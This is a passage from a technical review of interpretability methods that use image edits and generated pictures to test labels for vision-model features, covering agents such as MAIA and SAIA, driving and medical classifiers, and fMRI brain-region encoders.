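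As a remedy, it proposes rerunning the whole analysis on networks with the same design but random weights, and comparing the results. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 random ones, the probability of that by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Other baselines randomise only one block of the network, or use a copy from partway through training, which helps to show where and when a feature appeared.

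The paper doesn't test descriptions of image features, but there are good reasons to worry about their accuracy. Bouanani and colleagues' prompt requires exactly three concepts, so the VLM has to name something even if the images in the two grids differ only by chance. The program then picks the best label from a list of thousands, so one will often fit fairly well. The controls described so far don't rule this out. Kopf and colleagues compared true labels with random ones, and Ferrando and colleagues compared real features with random directions, but both used trained networks.

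A high score on an untrained network can be correct. A neuron with random weights may still respond to bright images, and "white background" could then describe it accurately. It would be more worrying if the method labelled such a neuron "spider web" and that label scored nearly as well as it does in a trained network. Editing the image would help to tell these cases apart, because erasing the web without changing the brightness should barely affect the untrained neuron's activation.

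## How do automated agents use image edits to revise a description?

Most labelling methods produce a description in a single pass. A researcher who doubted the description would edit an image, look at the new activation and reconsider, perhaps several times. An *agent* is a language model or VLM that automates this process by running in a loop with software tools, using the result of each experiment to choose the next. *LINE* (Section 6) also revises its labels, but it repeats the same test every time.

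### An agent that writes its own experiments

Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, apparently the first such agent for vision models, in 2024. It uses the VLM GPT-4V, which writes short Python programs that call on several tools:

- *Finding images.* One tool returns the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most, with the most active regions highlighted.
- *Drawing images.* Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a picture from a prompt.
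- *Editing images.* Stable Diffusion draws a picture, and InstructPix2Pix then changes it according to an instruction.
- *Measuring activation.* Another tool returns the neuron's activation on any image and shows where in the image it is active.
- *Describing images.* A new copy of GPT-4V, with no knowledge of the earlier experiments, describes a set of images or says what they have in common.

For the spider-web feature in Section 1, a run might go like this:

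1. MAIA retrieves the top-activating images, which show spiders in webs.
2. It lists possible causes, such as spiders, webs and thin radiating lines.
3. It writes an experiment that could rule one of them out. For example, it orders a picture of a spider in a web and a copy in which a leaf replaces the spider.
4. It reads the two activations. If the activation hardly changes, it drops "spider" from the list.
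5. It tests the remaining ideas, perhaps with a bicycle wheel for the radiating lines, and finally writes a description and a short label.

MAIA's editing tool has two limitations. It only edits pictures that MAIA has just generated, so MAIA can't use it to erase the spider from the photograph that activated the feature most. It also uses InstructPix2Pix, which is bad at removing things (Section 3), so MAIA is instructed to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, and to avoid the word "remove". If the activation then falls, the cause could be the loss of the bow tie or the shirt suppressing the neuron, and MAIA would have to try several replacements to tell which.

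### How good were MAIA's descriptions?

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons or channels from each of three networks. MILAN (Section 1) described the same neurons and channels using only their top-activating images. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of them using MAIA's tools, typically in about seven steps but sometimes in as many as 39. A language model then turned the descriptions into prompts for new pictures. The table shows the average activation on pictures that should activate the neuron or channel if the description is right.

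| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks, mostly because of the later layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, against 5.41 for MILAN's. In the three blocks before that, the two methods were about equal. The experts did much better than MAIA in some layers, such as the third block of ResNet-152, where their descriptions averaged 2.59 and MAIA's 1.28. However, the experts described only a quarter of the neurons, so the averages don't cover exactly the same neurons.

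Nobody knows the right description of a real neuron, so any such comparison is hard to interpret. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which examines agents that explain the internal workings of language models, warns that apparent agreement with explanations written by people can hide deeper problems. One way around this is to build artificial neurons that respond to known features.

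Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 of these *synthetic neurons* from a program that finds objects named in text. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or musical instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. A neuron's activation is the program's confidence that the concept is in the image. People saw the true description and two candidate descriptions, and chose the candidate that matched it better.

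| Comparison | Share of choices for the one named first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA against human experts | 0.53 |
| Human experts against MILAN | 0.83 |

MAIA was clearly better than MILAN, but its result against the experts is best read as a tie. The experts described only about 21 of the synthetic neurons, and ten people judged each comparison, so the standard error is at least three percentage points. The judges only picked the description closer to the truth, so the one they preferred may still have been wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't separate the results by type of neuron, so we can't tell how often MAIA found both causes when there were two. The synthetic neurons are also probably easier to describe than many real ones, because they respond only to things that an object detector can find. They can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the spoke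 pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

### Which tools made the difference?

To find out which tools mattered, the team ran MAIA with only the top-activating photographs, with only generated images, and with DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion. They scored each version with the same measure used for the real neurons above, but only on the quarter of those neurons that the experts had described.

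| Network | Photographs only | Generated pictures only | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

According to the paper, neither reduced version matched the full system on average, so real photographs and generated pictures are both useful. The better generator raised the scores for two of the three networks. It also slightly raised the activation on pictures that shouldn't activate those neurons, so a small part of the increase in the table doesn't reflect better descriptions.

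This experiment doesn't show how much the edits contributed, because the version that could edit pictures could also generate them, while the version with only photographs could do neither. The team found that bad edits sometimes led MAIA to a wrong description. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with changes that depended on the position of other objects and with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase, even though unusual combinations are often the most informative.

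### Finding neurons that ignore the background

MAIA can also sort neurons by what they respond to. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a set of generated images of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed usually appears against one kind of background, such as snow or jungle, but the pairings differ in the test images. A statistical method selected the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer. MAIA examined each one, often by generating all four breeds in several environments, and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. The team then trained a simple classifier on only those neurons, using the same biased data.

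| Neurons used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole last layer, original network | 512 | 0.731 |
| Statistical choice | 50 | 0.779 |
| Statistical choice | 22 | 0.757 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 0.705 |
| MAIA's choice from the 50 | 22 | 0.837 |
| Statistical choice, with balanced data | 147 | 0.830 |
| Statistical choice, with balanced data | 22 | 0.865 |

The other ways of choosing 22 neurons from biased data did much worse, so using fewer neurons doesn't explain the gain. MAIA's choice did about as well as a method that had access to 320 balanced pictures, in which the breeds weren't tied to their usual backgrounds. This test is more convincing than a comparison of descriptions, because the classifier improves only if MAIA has judged the neurons correctly. The setting was favourable, though. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the Spawrious pictures and MAIA made its own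 with version 1.5, so its test pictures probably looked much like the network's training pictures.

### Testing a conclusion before accepting it

MAIA sometimes stopped testing too early. If a generated picture activated a neuron more than any of the photographs did, MAIA could base its description on that picture. In one run, it did this with an underwater scene, giving a description specific to the scene without testing any alternative. This is a form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept evidence for an idea without looking for evidence against it. The team had tried to limit it by having a separate copy of GPT-4V describe the images, but they don't report how much this helped.

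In October 2025, some of the same researchers presented SAIA, an agent that has to test its conclusion before it can stop (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*). They used it to study the score that a model gives to an object, such as a vase, but the procedure would work for any feature. SAIA looks for *attribute reliance*, meaning that the score depends on something besides the object, such as flowers in the vase. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and much the same tools as MAIA, but it can also edit real photographs.

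When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a *self-evaluation* begins:

1. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should get a high score if the conclusion is right. They show the object with the attribute.
2. It writes ten more for pictures that should get a low score. They show the object without the attribute.
3. An image generator draws all 20, and the model under study scores them.
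4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops.
5. Otherwise it receives the pictures and scores, along with the ten real photographs that scored highest, and starts another round of experiments.

SAIA can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. The instructions for each new round attribute the previous conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the language model more likely to criticize it.

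Li and colleagues document a run in which SAIA studied a model that detected teddy bears. After some experiments, SAIA concluded that the model responded more strongly to teddy bears in educational settings. In its self-evaluation, SAIA then generated pictures of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere. The scores didn't fit its conclusion, because the highest went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, whatever the setting. SAIA therefore narrowed its explanation from "educational settings" to "child interaction" and used this to guide its next experiments.

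Labeling this feature "educational settings" is like labeling the web feature "spider", because children often appear in classrooms, as spiders do on webs. SAIA could correct the label because some generated images showed a classroom without a child playing with the bear, or such a child outside a classroom. If the two had always appeared together, the test would not have ruled out "educational settings".

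Testing rival explanations against each other should reduce this risk. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) does this for features of language models. Its agent proposes competing explanations, tests them with controlled changes to the prompt, and revises them in response to criticism from a language model. These explanations were better than ones written in a single pass. Controlled changes are easier in text than in images, because an agent can replace one word and leave the others unchanged.

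### Models with a planted weakness

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models that each rely on a known attribute. Each one combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For instance, a bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach. If the bird is somewhere else, the score drops by an amount the researchers can set. If there is no bird, the score is low.

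Between them, the models rely on 18 kinds of attribute, including an object's colour or material, its surroundings, and the age or sex of the person using it. Some go against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, to test whether SAIA's conclusions come from the model's behaviour or from common associations.

The main measure is the *predictiveness score*. A language model uses the agent's description to write prompts for ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of the 20 pictures that score as predicted. For example, if nine of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, the predictiveness score is 16/20, or 0.80.

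The predictiveness of SAIA's descriptions rose over successive rounds and ended higher than that of a method using only top-scoring images or a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. Some improvement is expected, because the predictiveness score is very similar to SAIA's self-evaluation, and the agent keeps going until it passes that evaluation. But SAIA still did better when Li and colleagues ran ten MAIA-style agents on each model and kept the most predictive description, so repeated attempts alone don't explain its lead.

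SAIA's lead was smaller when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true answer. When the planted reliance was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over those of the three alternatives in only 59% to 62% of comparisons (50% would be a tie). This suggests that a description can predict scores better without being much closer to the real cause.

SAIA also scored lower on the models that went against stereotypes than on those that followed them, though its scores on both improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's assumptions limit which explanations it proposes, and self-evaluation can't fully correct this because it tests only those explanations.

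### When a model relies on two attributes

Another ten models relied on two attributes. Five needed both, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and five needed only one of them. The table shows how many models in each group had both, one or neither of their attributes identified.

| Agent | Needs both: both / one / neither found | Needs either: both / one / neither found |
|---|---|---|
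| MAIA-style agent | 0 / 4 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| SAIA | 4 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 3 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the models that required both, but in only 20% of those where either one was enough. Self-evaluation suits models that require both. If a model responds to wooden benches on beaches and SAIA has found only "wooden", many of its pictures will show wooden benches elsewhere and get low scores, so it has to keep looking.

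Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did worse on models that respond to either of two attributes because it stopped once it had found one. This can't be the whole explanation, since it found neither attribute in three of the five models. For the detector that preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that the model favoured "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the description includes features that often occur with one cause, but it misses the other. To find both causes, an agent would have to remove them together or add each to a picture that has neither (Section 2). Five models of each kind are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the difference between 4 and 0 for models that need both attributes is hard to dismiss.

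### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also used SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a model that detects objects in street scenes. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects cyclists better from behind or at an angle. The team then chose real photographs with and without each attribute and compared the scores.

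| Model and object | Generated pictures: with / without | Real photographs: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference had the expected sign in all five cases, so these findings aren't just artifacts of the image generator. But the size of the difference varied a great deal. In real photographs, it nearly disappeared for teachers and wine glasses and grew for YOLOv8. The photographs also differed in other ways. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may be smaller, darker or partly hidden, and any of these could lower the score. A more direct test would be to add a crosswalk to a photograph of a pedestrian on a plain road and see whether the score rises.

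### Did the edits help, or only the generated pictures?

Both agents can edit images, but much of the evidence for their success comes from new images rather than edited ones. SAIA's self-evaluation uses no edits, and the images that corrected the teddy-bear explanation were all new. Li and colleagues also don't test SAIA without its editing tool.

New pictures can expose a bad description without any edits. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed procedure with no agent. It groups a neuron's top-activating images, proposes two concepts for each group, generates pictures of each concept and measures how reliably they activate the neuron. For one neuron, the concepts proposed from the top images included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards had an activation rate of 0.26, while pictures of the coats had one of 0.98. Descriptions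 for one layer of ResNet-50 averaged 86% on this test, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But the method rejects concepts that fail the test, so its high score is partly a result of that selection.

Li and colleagues tested how SAIA handles faulty image generation by replacing half of its prompts for new pictures with empty ones, so that the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases and either ignored the bad pictures or changed its approach. When a generated picture didn't match the prompt, SAIA sometimes edited one of the top-scoring photographs to get the picture it needed. Editing was therefore at least a useful fallback, but nobody has measured how much it improved the final descriptions.

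Another experiment used a tie detector that preferred men. When SAIA asked for "a person", Li and colleagues changed this to "a man" in a share of the requests that varied from none to all, and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right answer every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. Even without these changes, the generator nearly always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. Editing the picture to replace the man with a woman and keep the tie could help, because it would directly test whether the detector prefers men.

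Edits should be especially useful to agents because agents often draw conclusions from very few images, a weakness that Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge in MAIA. With the figures from Section 2, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, the difference between two unrelated pictures has a standard error of 0.28, while the difference within an edited pair has a standard error of 0.09. SAIA's self-evaluation, which compares ten unrelated pictures with ten others, also has a standard error of 0.09. One edited pair can therefore be as precise as the whole self-evaluation, but only for its own scene and only if the edit changes nothing beyond what was intended.

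SAIA's instructions include an example that generates five pictures from the same prompt and averages their scores, which reduces the influence of any single picture. A self-evaluation could use edited pairs for precision and new pictures for variety, and running it on the same test models could show whether this improves the descriptions.

### Describing only the features that matter

Agents are slower than other labelling methods. Ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. At three rounds of 15 minutes each, describing all 8,192 latents of a fairly small sparse autoencoder would take more than eight months and cost over $7,000.

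*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) reduces this work by choosing the latents before describing them. It builds classifiers that make predictions from a short list of concepts that people can inspect. It selects latents one at a time from an SAE's 8,192, choosing each to fix the mistakes that the classifier is still making. It selected 34 latents for a task with ten easily distinguished classes, and 447 for a harder one with skin photographs. At the speed assumed above, an agent could describe the 34 in about a day.

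The agent is an open-source version of MAIA. It uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, with one FLUX model to generate images and another to edit them. It has 25 rounds before it must give a final description.

Its instructions are more specific about edits than MAIA's. They treat the name of an object, such as "dog", as a starting point, and ask which property of the object the latent responds to:

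| Property | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| Colour | Recolour the picture or make it grey |
| Texture | Change or blur the surface but keep the outline |
| Part or whole | Crop the picture to the part alone |
| Surroundings | Show the object and its background separately |

The agent must state which properties the latent doesn't need and give a confidence from 0 to 100, with a reason. Some of the resulting names are very precise, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head".

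But using a small VLM required compromises. The top-activating images took up too much of its memory, so the agent reasoned from only a written summary of four of them. If the summary doesn't mention the webs behind the spiders, the agent may never test them. The instructions allow it to answer without experimenting if the summary seems decisive. They also state several times that their own examples, such as dogs on grass, are not evidence about the latent, which suggests that the agent had previously treated them as evidence.

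Stammer and colleagues don't measure how many of the names are right, and they point out a doubtful one. The agent named one latent "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of its top-activating images seem to show chainsaw handles, so the latent may respond to handle-like mechanical parts in general. Replacing the nozzle in one of the photographs with a chainsaw handle, and keeping the rest the same, would test this. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the names before anyone relies on them, which is practical for a few dozen latents but not for thousands.

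## What has the method shown about driving models, medical images and the brain?

Researchers have used edited images to study models that plan a car's path, classifiers of medical images such as retinal scans, and parts of the brain. Labels in these settings are harder to check by looking at the images than a label like "fuel nozzle". Researchers can run a driving model or a medical classifier on an edited image and read off the response. To measure a brain's response, they have to show the image to a person or an animal and record the brain's activity. Most of the brain studies below use a second model to predict the response instead.

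### Traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians

Gagvani and colleagues studied a model that plans the next five seconds of a car's path. It receives an image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight. The motion and the instruction determine a starting list of 384 numbers, and four processing blocks then add information from the image. The model uses the final list to generate 50 paths, estimates the error of each and picks the one with the lowest estimate. The team trained an SAE with 384 latents on this final list.

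Top-activating images could easily mislead here. The latents fell into four groups, each made up of latents that tended to be active together, and the most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. Two of the groups corresponded to driving straight, one at low speed and one at high speed. So a latent whose top scenes all show red lights may be responding only to the car standing still.

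To find out how much the image matters, the team ran the model six times on each of 9,000 images, once for each combination of the three route instructions and two histories (a stationary car and one moving steadily at about 6 metres per second). They then calculated how much of the variation in the latents was due to each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
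| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Route and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and route in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and history in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

The image accounts for 14.3% of the variation directly and another 18.5% in combination with other inputs, as when a red light affects a latent only if the car is moving. Because these add up to about a third, the latents don't just copy the route and the speed. The shares depend on the settings, and the image would probably have accounted for more of the variation if the range of speeds had been narrower. The shares also don't show what in the image matters, which could be the weather or the width of the road.

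The object detector, VLM and image editor from Section 3 make at most one change to each scene, from a fixed list of ten. They edited 615 of 1,000 scenes. They turned a green light red in 193 scenes and a red light green in 95, and added a pedestrian in 145 and a stop sign in 46. The driving model processed both versions of each scene with the same history and route, so only the image could cause a difference. The team divided each latent's activation difference by its usual spread over ordinary scenes.

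In one pair, turning a green light red strongly changed a small set of latents, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign changed the latents differently and shortened the path. These examples show that some latents respond to visible objects, which grouping the latents by route and speed could not show. Because the examples were selected, they don't measure how often a new red light stops the car.

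It is less clear what those latents represent. They come from the last step before the model chooses a path, and a red light, a stop sign and a pedestrian are all reasons to stop. A latent that rises after all three edits may therefore represent stopping rather than any of the objects. Telling these apart requires an edit that adds an object without adding a reason to stop. The team made one by accident when the editor put a pedestrian on a sidewalk, well away from the car's path, but they list it as a failure because it doesn't affect driving.

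Other failures were real, as in one scene where the editor placed a stop sign oddly, distorted the street and deleted some parked cars. The team compared edited images with the originals rather than with sham edits, but their data allow a partial control. Any general effect of the editor should shift a latent in the same direction whether a light is turned red or green, while an effect of the light's colour should shift it in opposite directions.

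The team also tested whether the latents that respond to a reason to stop make the car brake. For each of the most responsive latents, they raised its activation directly, ran the rest of the model and measured the change in braking. The direction of this change matched the latent's response to the edit in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other.

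Raising latent 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where the team tried it, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. Some latents therefore clearly influence braking, but a latent's response to a red light is a poor guide to which ones do. All of these results come from recorded scenes in which the car never acts on the plan, so the effect on actual driving is unknown.

### Medical specialists and edited scans

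Medical researchers started using counterfactual images earlier, mostly to explain a classifier's decision rather than an internal feature. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) made such images for people without medical training. Most explanations of image classifiers highlight the important region of a picture, but the relevant information in medical images is often a texture or a structure. Highlighting a region doesn't show what about its texture matters.

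*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used StylEx, the method from Section 5 that finds influential attributes without a prior guess, to generate pictures for classifiers of eye photographs, retina images and chest X-rays. Some of the classifiers predicted conditions such as high blood pressure, and others predicted a patient's sex or race. A panel of technical, medical and social experts then reviewed each attribute and discussed why it might be linked to the prediction. According to the study, this revealed associations that technical or clinical experts would probably have missed on their own.

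A panel like this can recognise a known sign of disease, or suspect that a pattern comes from how a hospital takes its images. But its members have to interpret whatever the generator changed, which may be several things at once (Section 5). *TACE* (2024) reports that StylEx often altered the shape of the organ, producing anatomy that doesn't match any real condition.

Newer methods make more convincing images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025) used a diffusion model guided by a classifier to edit retinal images, and eye specialists could hardly tell the results from real ones. The classifier is therefore less likely to have reacted to crude artifacts, but an unrequested change may also look natural enough for a specialist to miss.

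*Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* (2026) requires less interpretation because it specifies each edit as a measured change in the geometry of the vertebrae and discs. A diffusion model then generates an X-ray to match. The edits are graded, like those in Section 2, but their strength is a physical quantity. The classifier's probability of disease rose in proportion to the severity of the change. But the diffusion model also receives the disease class, so it may add other signs of disease along with the altered geometry.

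Researchers can occasionally compare an edit with a known true pattern. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026), a survey, describes a method that adds or removes signs of disease in brain scans to make a classifier more or less confident. The method's changes correlated highly with the true disease patterns. Researchers have no such pattern for photographs of spiders and webs. The scan method targets a classifier's output, but similar edits would be a natural way to test labels for internal features, such as those of the melanoma model in Section 6.

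### Learning a difference without words

All of these medical studies relied on an expert or a measurement to identify what changed. Chiquier and colleagues asked whether people could learn a difference from edited images when nobody had described it in words. Their method, DIFFusion, turns an image of one class into an image of the other by adding the difference between the classes' average CLIP lists (Section 3). They tested it as a teaching aid for telling apart two kinds of simulated black hole and for telling monarch butterflies from viceroys, which look very similar.

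Three groups of ten people studied examples for three minutes and then labelled 50 images, half from each class. One group saw ordinary images of both classes. The other two groups saw videos of an original image changing into its edited version, made with either DIFFusion or the best rival method.

| What people studied | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
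| Videos from the best rival method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The improvement over ordinary images was statistically significant in both tasks, despite the small groups. Videos from the rival method didn't help, so the benefit came from the quality of the edits, not the video format. DIFFusion also made people's scores more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 13.7 to 4.8 percentage points for black holes and from 22.8 to 10.4 for butterflies.

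In the black-hole pairs, the team noticed that one kind has more even wisps and a less prominent bright ring, a difference specialists had not identified before. The user study supports the pictures but doesn't test this description, because people could have learned something else from the videos. Giving another group only the description would test it. The description might well do worse than the pictures, as the VLM's one-sentence descriptions did in Section 6.

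The test also can't distinguish a real difference between two classes from a difference between their photographs. Chiquier and colleagues found that turning squirreltail, a grass from dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in damper ones, changed the background more than the plant. Someone who learned to look at the background would do well on a test with photographs from the same collection, and badly on plants in a greenhouse. But when the method turned dachshunds into corgis, it mainly changed the dogs, even though the two breeds appeared in different surroundings.

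DIFFusion also worked on scans of the retina, where it smoothed out the small bumps caused by deposits called drusen. Classifiers assigned 98% of these edits to the new class. But nobody was tested on the retina images, so we don't know whether pairs of original and edited scans would help doctors learn to read them.

The same design could test how well people understand an internal feature. They would study pairs of images in which an edit raised or lowered the feature's activation, then predict which of two new photographs activates it more. Gu and colleagues gave a VLM a similar test (Section 6), but apparently nobody has tried it with people and diffusion edits.

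### Editing a photograph for a region of the brain

Neuroscientists who study vision often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small volumes of the brain called *voxels*, each about a cubic millimetre. Some brain regions respond most strongly to one kind of image. The fusiform face area (FFA) responds most to faces, the extrastriate body area (EBA) to bodies and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to places. The studies below use the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs three times. An *encoder* is a model trained on such recordings to predict the response to any image.

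*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) used a diffusion model to generate images from scratch that should strongly activate a chosen brain region, and asked people what the images showed. Each image started from different random noise, so the images differed in many ways that had nothing to do with the region. In *BrainACTIV* (2025), García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues therefore edited existing photographs, so that each result could be compared with its original.

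BrainACTIV first fits a linear formula to the recorded responses:

response = w · e/‖e‖ + b

Here e is CLIP's list of numbers for a photograph, and w and b come from the fit. Moving e towards w should raise the region's response, and moving it towards −w should lower the response. The method adjusts the target, w or −w, to resemble CLIP's lists for natural images. The setting α determines how far e moves, so if the angle between e and the target is 60 degrees, α = 0.25 turns e by 15 degrees and α = 1 turns it all the way. Stable Diffusion then draws the new picture from the altered list, starting from the photograph with noise added, as in SDEdit.

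For each person and each of six brain regions, the team edited 120 photographs that had close to average recorded responses, using ten strengths in each direction. Two encoders predicted the responses to the edited pictures, which nobody viewed in a scanner. Neither encoder used CLIP, which reduces the risk that the edits worked only because of a quirk in the model that produced them. The predicted responses rose and fell as intended in all six regions.

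The edited pictures kept the layout of the originals but changed much more than one thing. On a standard measure of perceptual distance, the strongest edits scored between 0.24 and 0.31, about half the 0.55 for two unrelated photographs.

García Cerdas and colleagues used CLIP instead of human raters to measure how much the edits increased or decreased each of 16 categories, such as faces, text and furniture. Raising the FFA's predicted response added faces, raising the EBA's added body parts, and raising the PPA's added buildings, rooms or similar structures, all of which agrees with decades of earlier research. Some results were new. For example, lowering the predicted response of the retrosplenial cortex, another region that responds more to places, increased the amount of food in the images.

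The agreement is reassuring, but the new results need more caution. The direction w comes from ordinary photographs, so it also includes things that often accompany the real cause, as do the average lists in DIFFusion. The categories also come from CLIP, so the scores partly recover what the method put into the picture. García Cerdas and colleagues suspect that their adjustment for natural images favours food in some cases, because food often appears in photographs of small objects.

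### When lowering is not the reverse of raising

BrainACTIV assumes that whatever lowers a region's response is the exact opposite of whatever raises it. The encoded absences in Section 2 are a reason to doubt this, since a feature that responds to one thing can be suppressed by something unrelated. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vis-Lens, a method that drops the assumption. It trains a variational autoencoder to compress CLIP's lists into a space with two centres, one for images that raise the region's response and one for images that lower it. Training pulls an image with response r towards the matching centre, within a range proportional to 1/|r|, so the range for a response of 2 is a quarter of the range for a response of 0.5. Vis-Lens edits a photograph by moving its position in this space towards one of the centres and generating the resulting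 image with a diffusion model.

The team compared Vis-Lens with their own version of BrainACTIV. The table shows the predicted change in each brain region's response. The first three regions are less well understood, the next two prefer faces, and the last two prefer bodies and places.

| Region | Raising: Vis-Lens | Raising: BrainACTIV | Lowering: Vis-Lens | Lowering: BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
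| TE2p | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| IP0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.70 | 0.19 |
| IP1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| OFA | 1.05 | 1.16 | −0.66 | 0.21 |
| FFA | 0.89 | 0.98 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
| EBA | 0.96 | 1.16 | −0.81 | −0.67 |
| OPA | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.82 | −0.17 |

BrainACTIV was as good as Vis-Lens or better at raising the response in the four well-known regions. But when the goal was to lower the response, BrainACTIV raised it in four of the seven regions, while Vis-Lens lowered it in all seven. This supports treating increases and decreases separately. An encoder predicted all of these responses. The trends were similar with an encoder for a different person, though some of the decreases were considerably smaller.

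Vis-Lens, however, has a serious drawback for contrastive pairs. In this comparison, the diffusion model started from pure noise, so only the altered CLIP list connected the new picture to the photograph, and the layout, background and details could all change. The pictures show what a region might prefer, but finding out which part of a picture matters would require further edits.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also applied Vis-Lens to single units in two artificial networks. The images that most activated one unit showed green plants and insects, and Vis-Lens produced similar pictures that activated the unit more strongly than BrainACTIV's did. These are only two examples, but the activations here are exact because the team could run the networks on the new pictures.

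### Adding and removing what a description names

In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) produce a sentence about a voxel and then test it, which none of these other methods does. They trained an encoder to predict the responses of 83,071 voxels in four people from the internal activity of LLaVA, a vision-language model. On average, the encoder explained about 30% of the variation in a voxel's response.

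For each voxel and photograph, the MINE method finds the 50 image patches that contribute most to the prediction. It converts LLaVA's activity at each patch into the ten closest words, which gives 500 words, many of them repeated. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarises these words in a short description. The words therefore come from inside the model that makes the prediction rather than from a person looking at the photographs.

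To test a description, an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, removes the thing it names from a photograph with a high response, or adds it to one with a low response. The predicted responses moved in the expected direction on average. The team also calculated how much of the gap between the two photographs an addition closes:

faithfulness = (response after adding − low response) / (high response − low response)

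If the low response is 0.1, the high response is 0.9 and the addition raises the low response to 0.5, the faithfulness is 0.5. For comparison, the editor also added things that the same procedure had named from randomly chosen patches. These sham edits still add something from the same photograph. The original descriptions had significantly higher faithfulness, so merely adding an object doesn't explain the result.

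MINE also combines the descriptions for many photographs into a profile of each voxel. Edits based on these profiles raised the predicted responses more than edits based on single photographs. However, the comparison was biased toward the profiles, because the team built them from the edits that had worked best and tested them on the same low-response photographs instead of new ones.

Some of the profiles are more specific than the regions' usual names. One voxel in the FFA apparently responds to close-ups of animal faces, and another to uniforms and people behind glass. The shared profile for the EBA mentions athletes, especially surfers and skiers. This may reflect the photographs more than the brain, because the collection contains many surfers and skiers, whose bodies are in full view. Replacing a surfer with someone standing in a kitchen in the same pose would help to separate the effect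 of the body from that of the sport.

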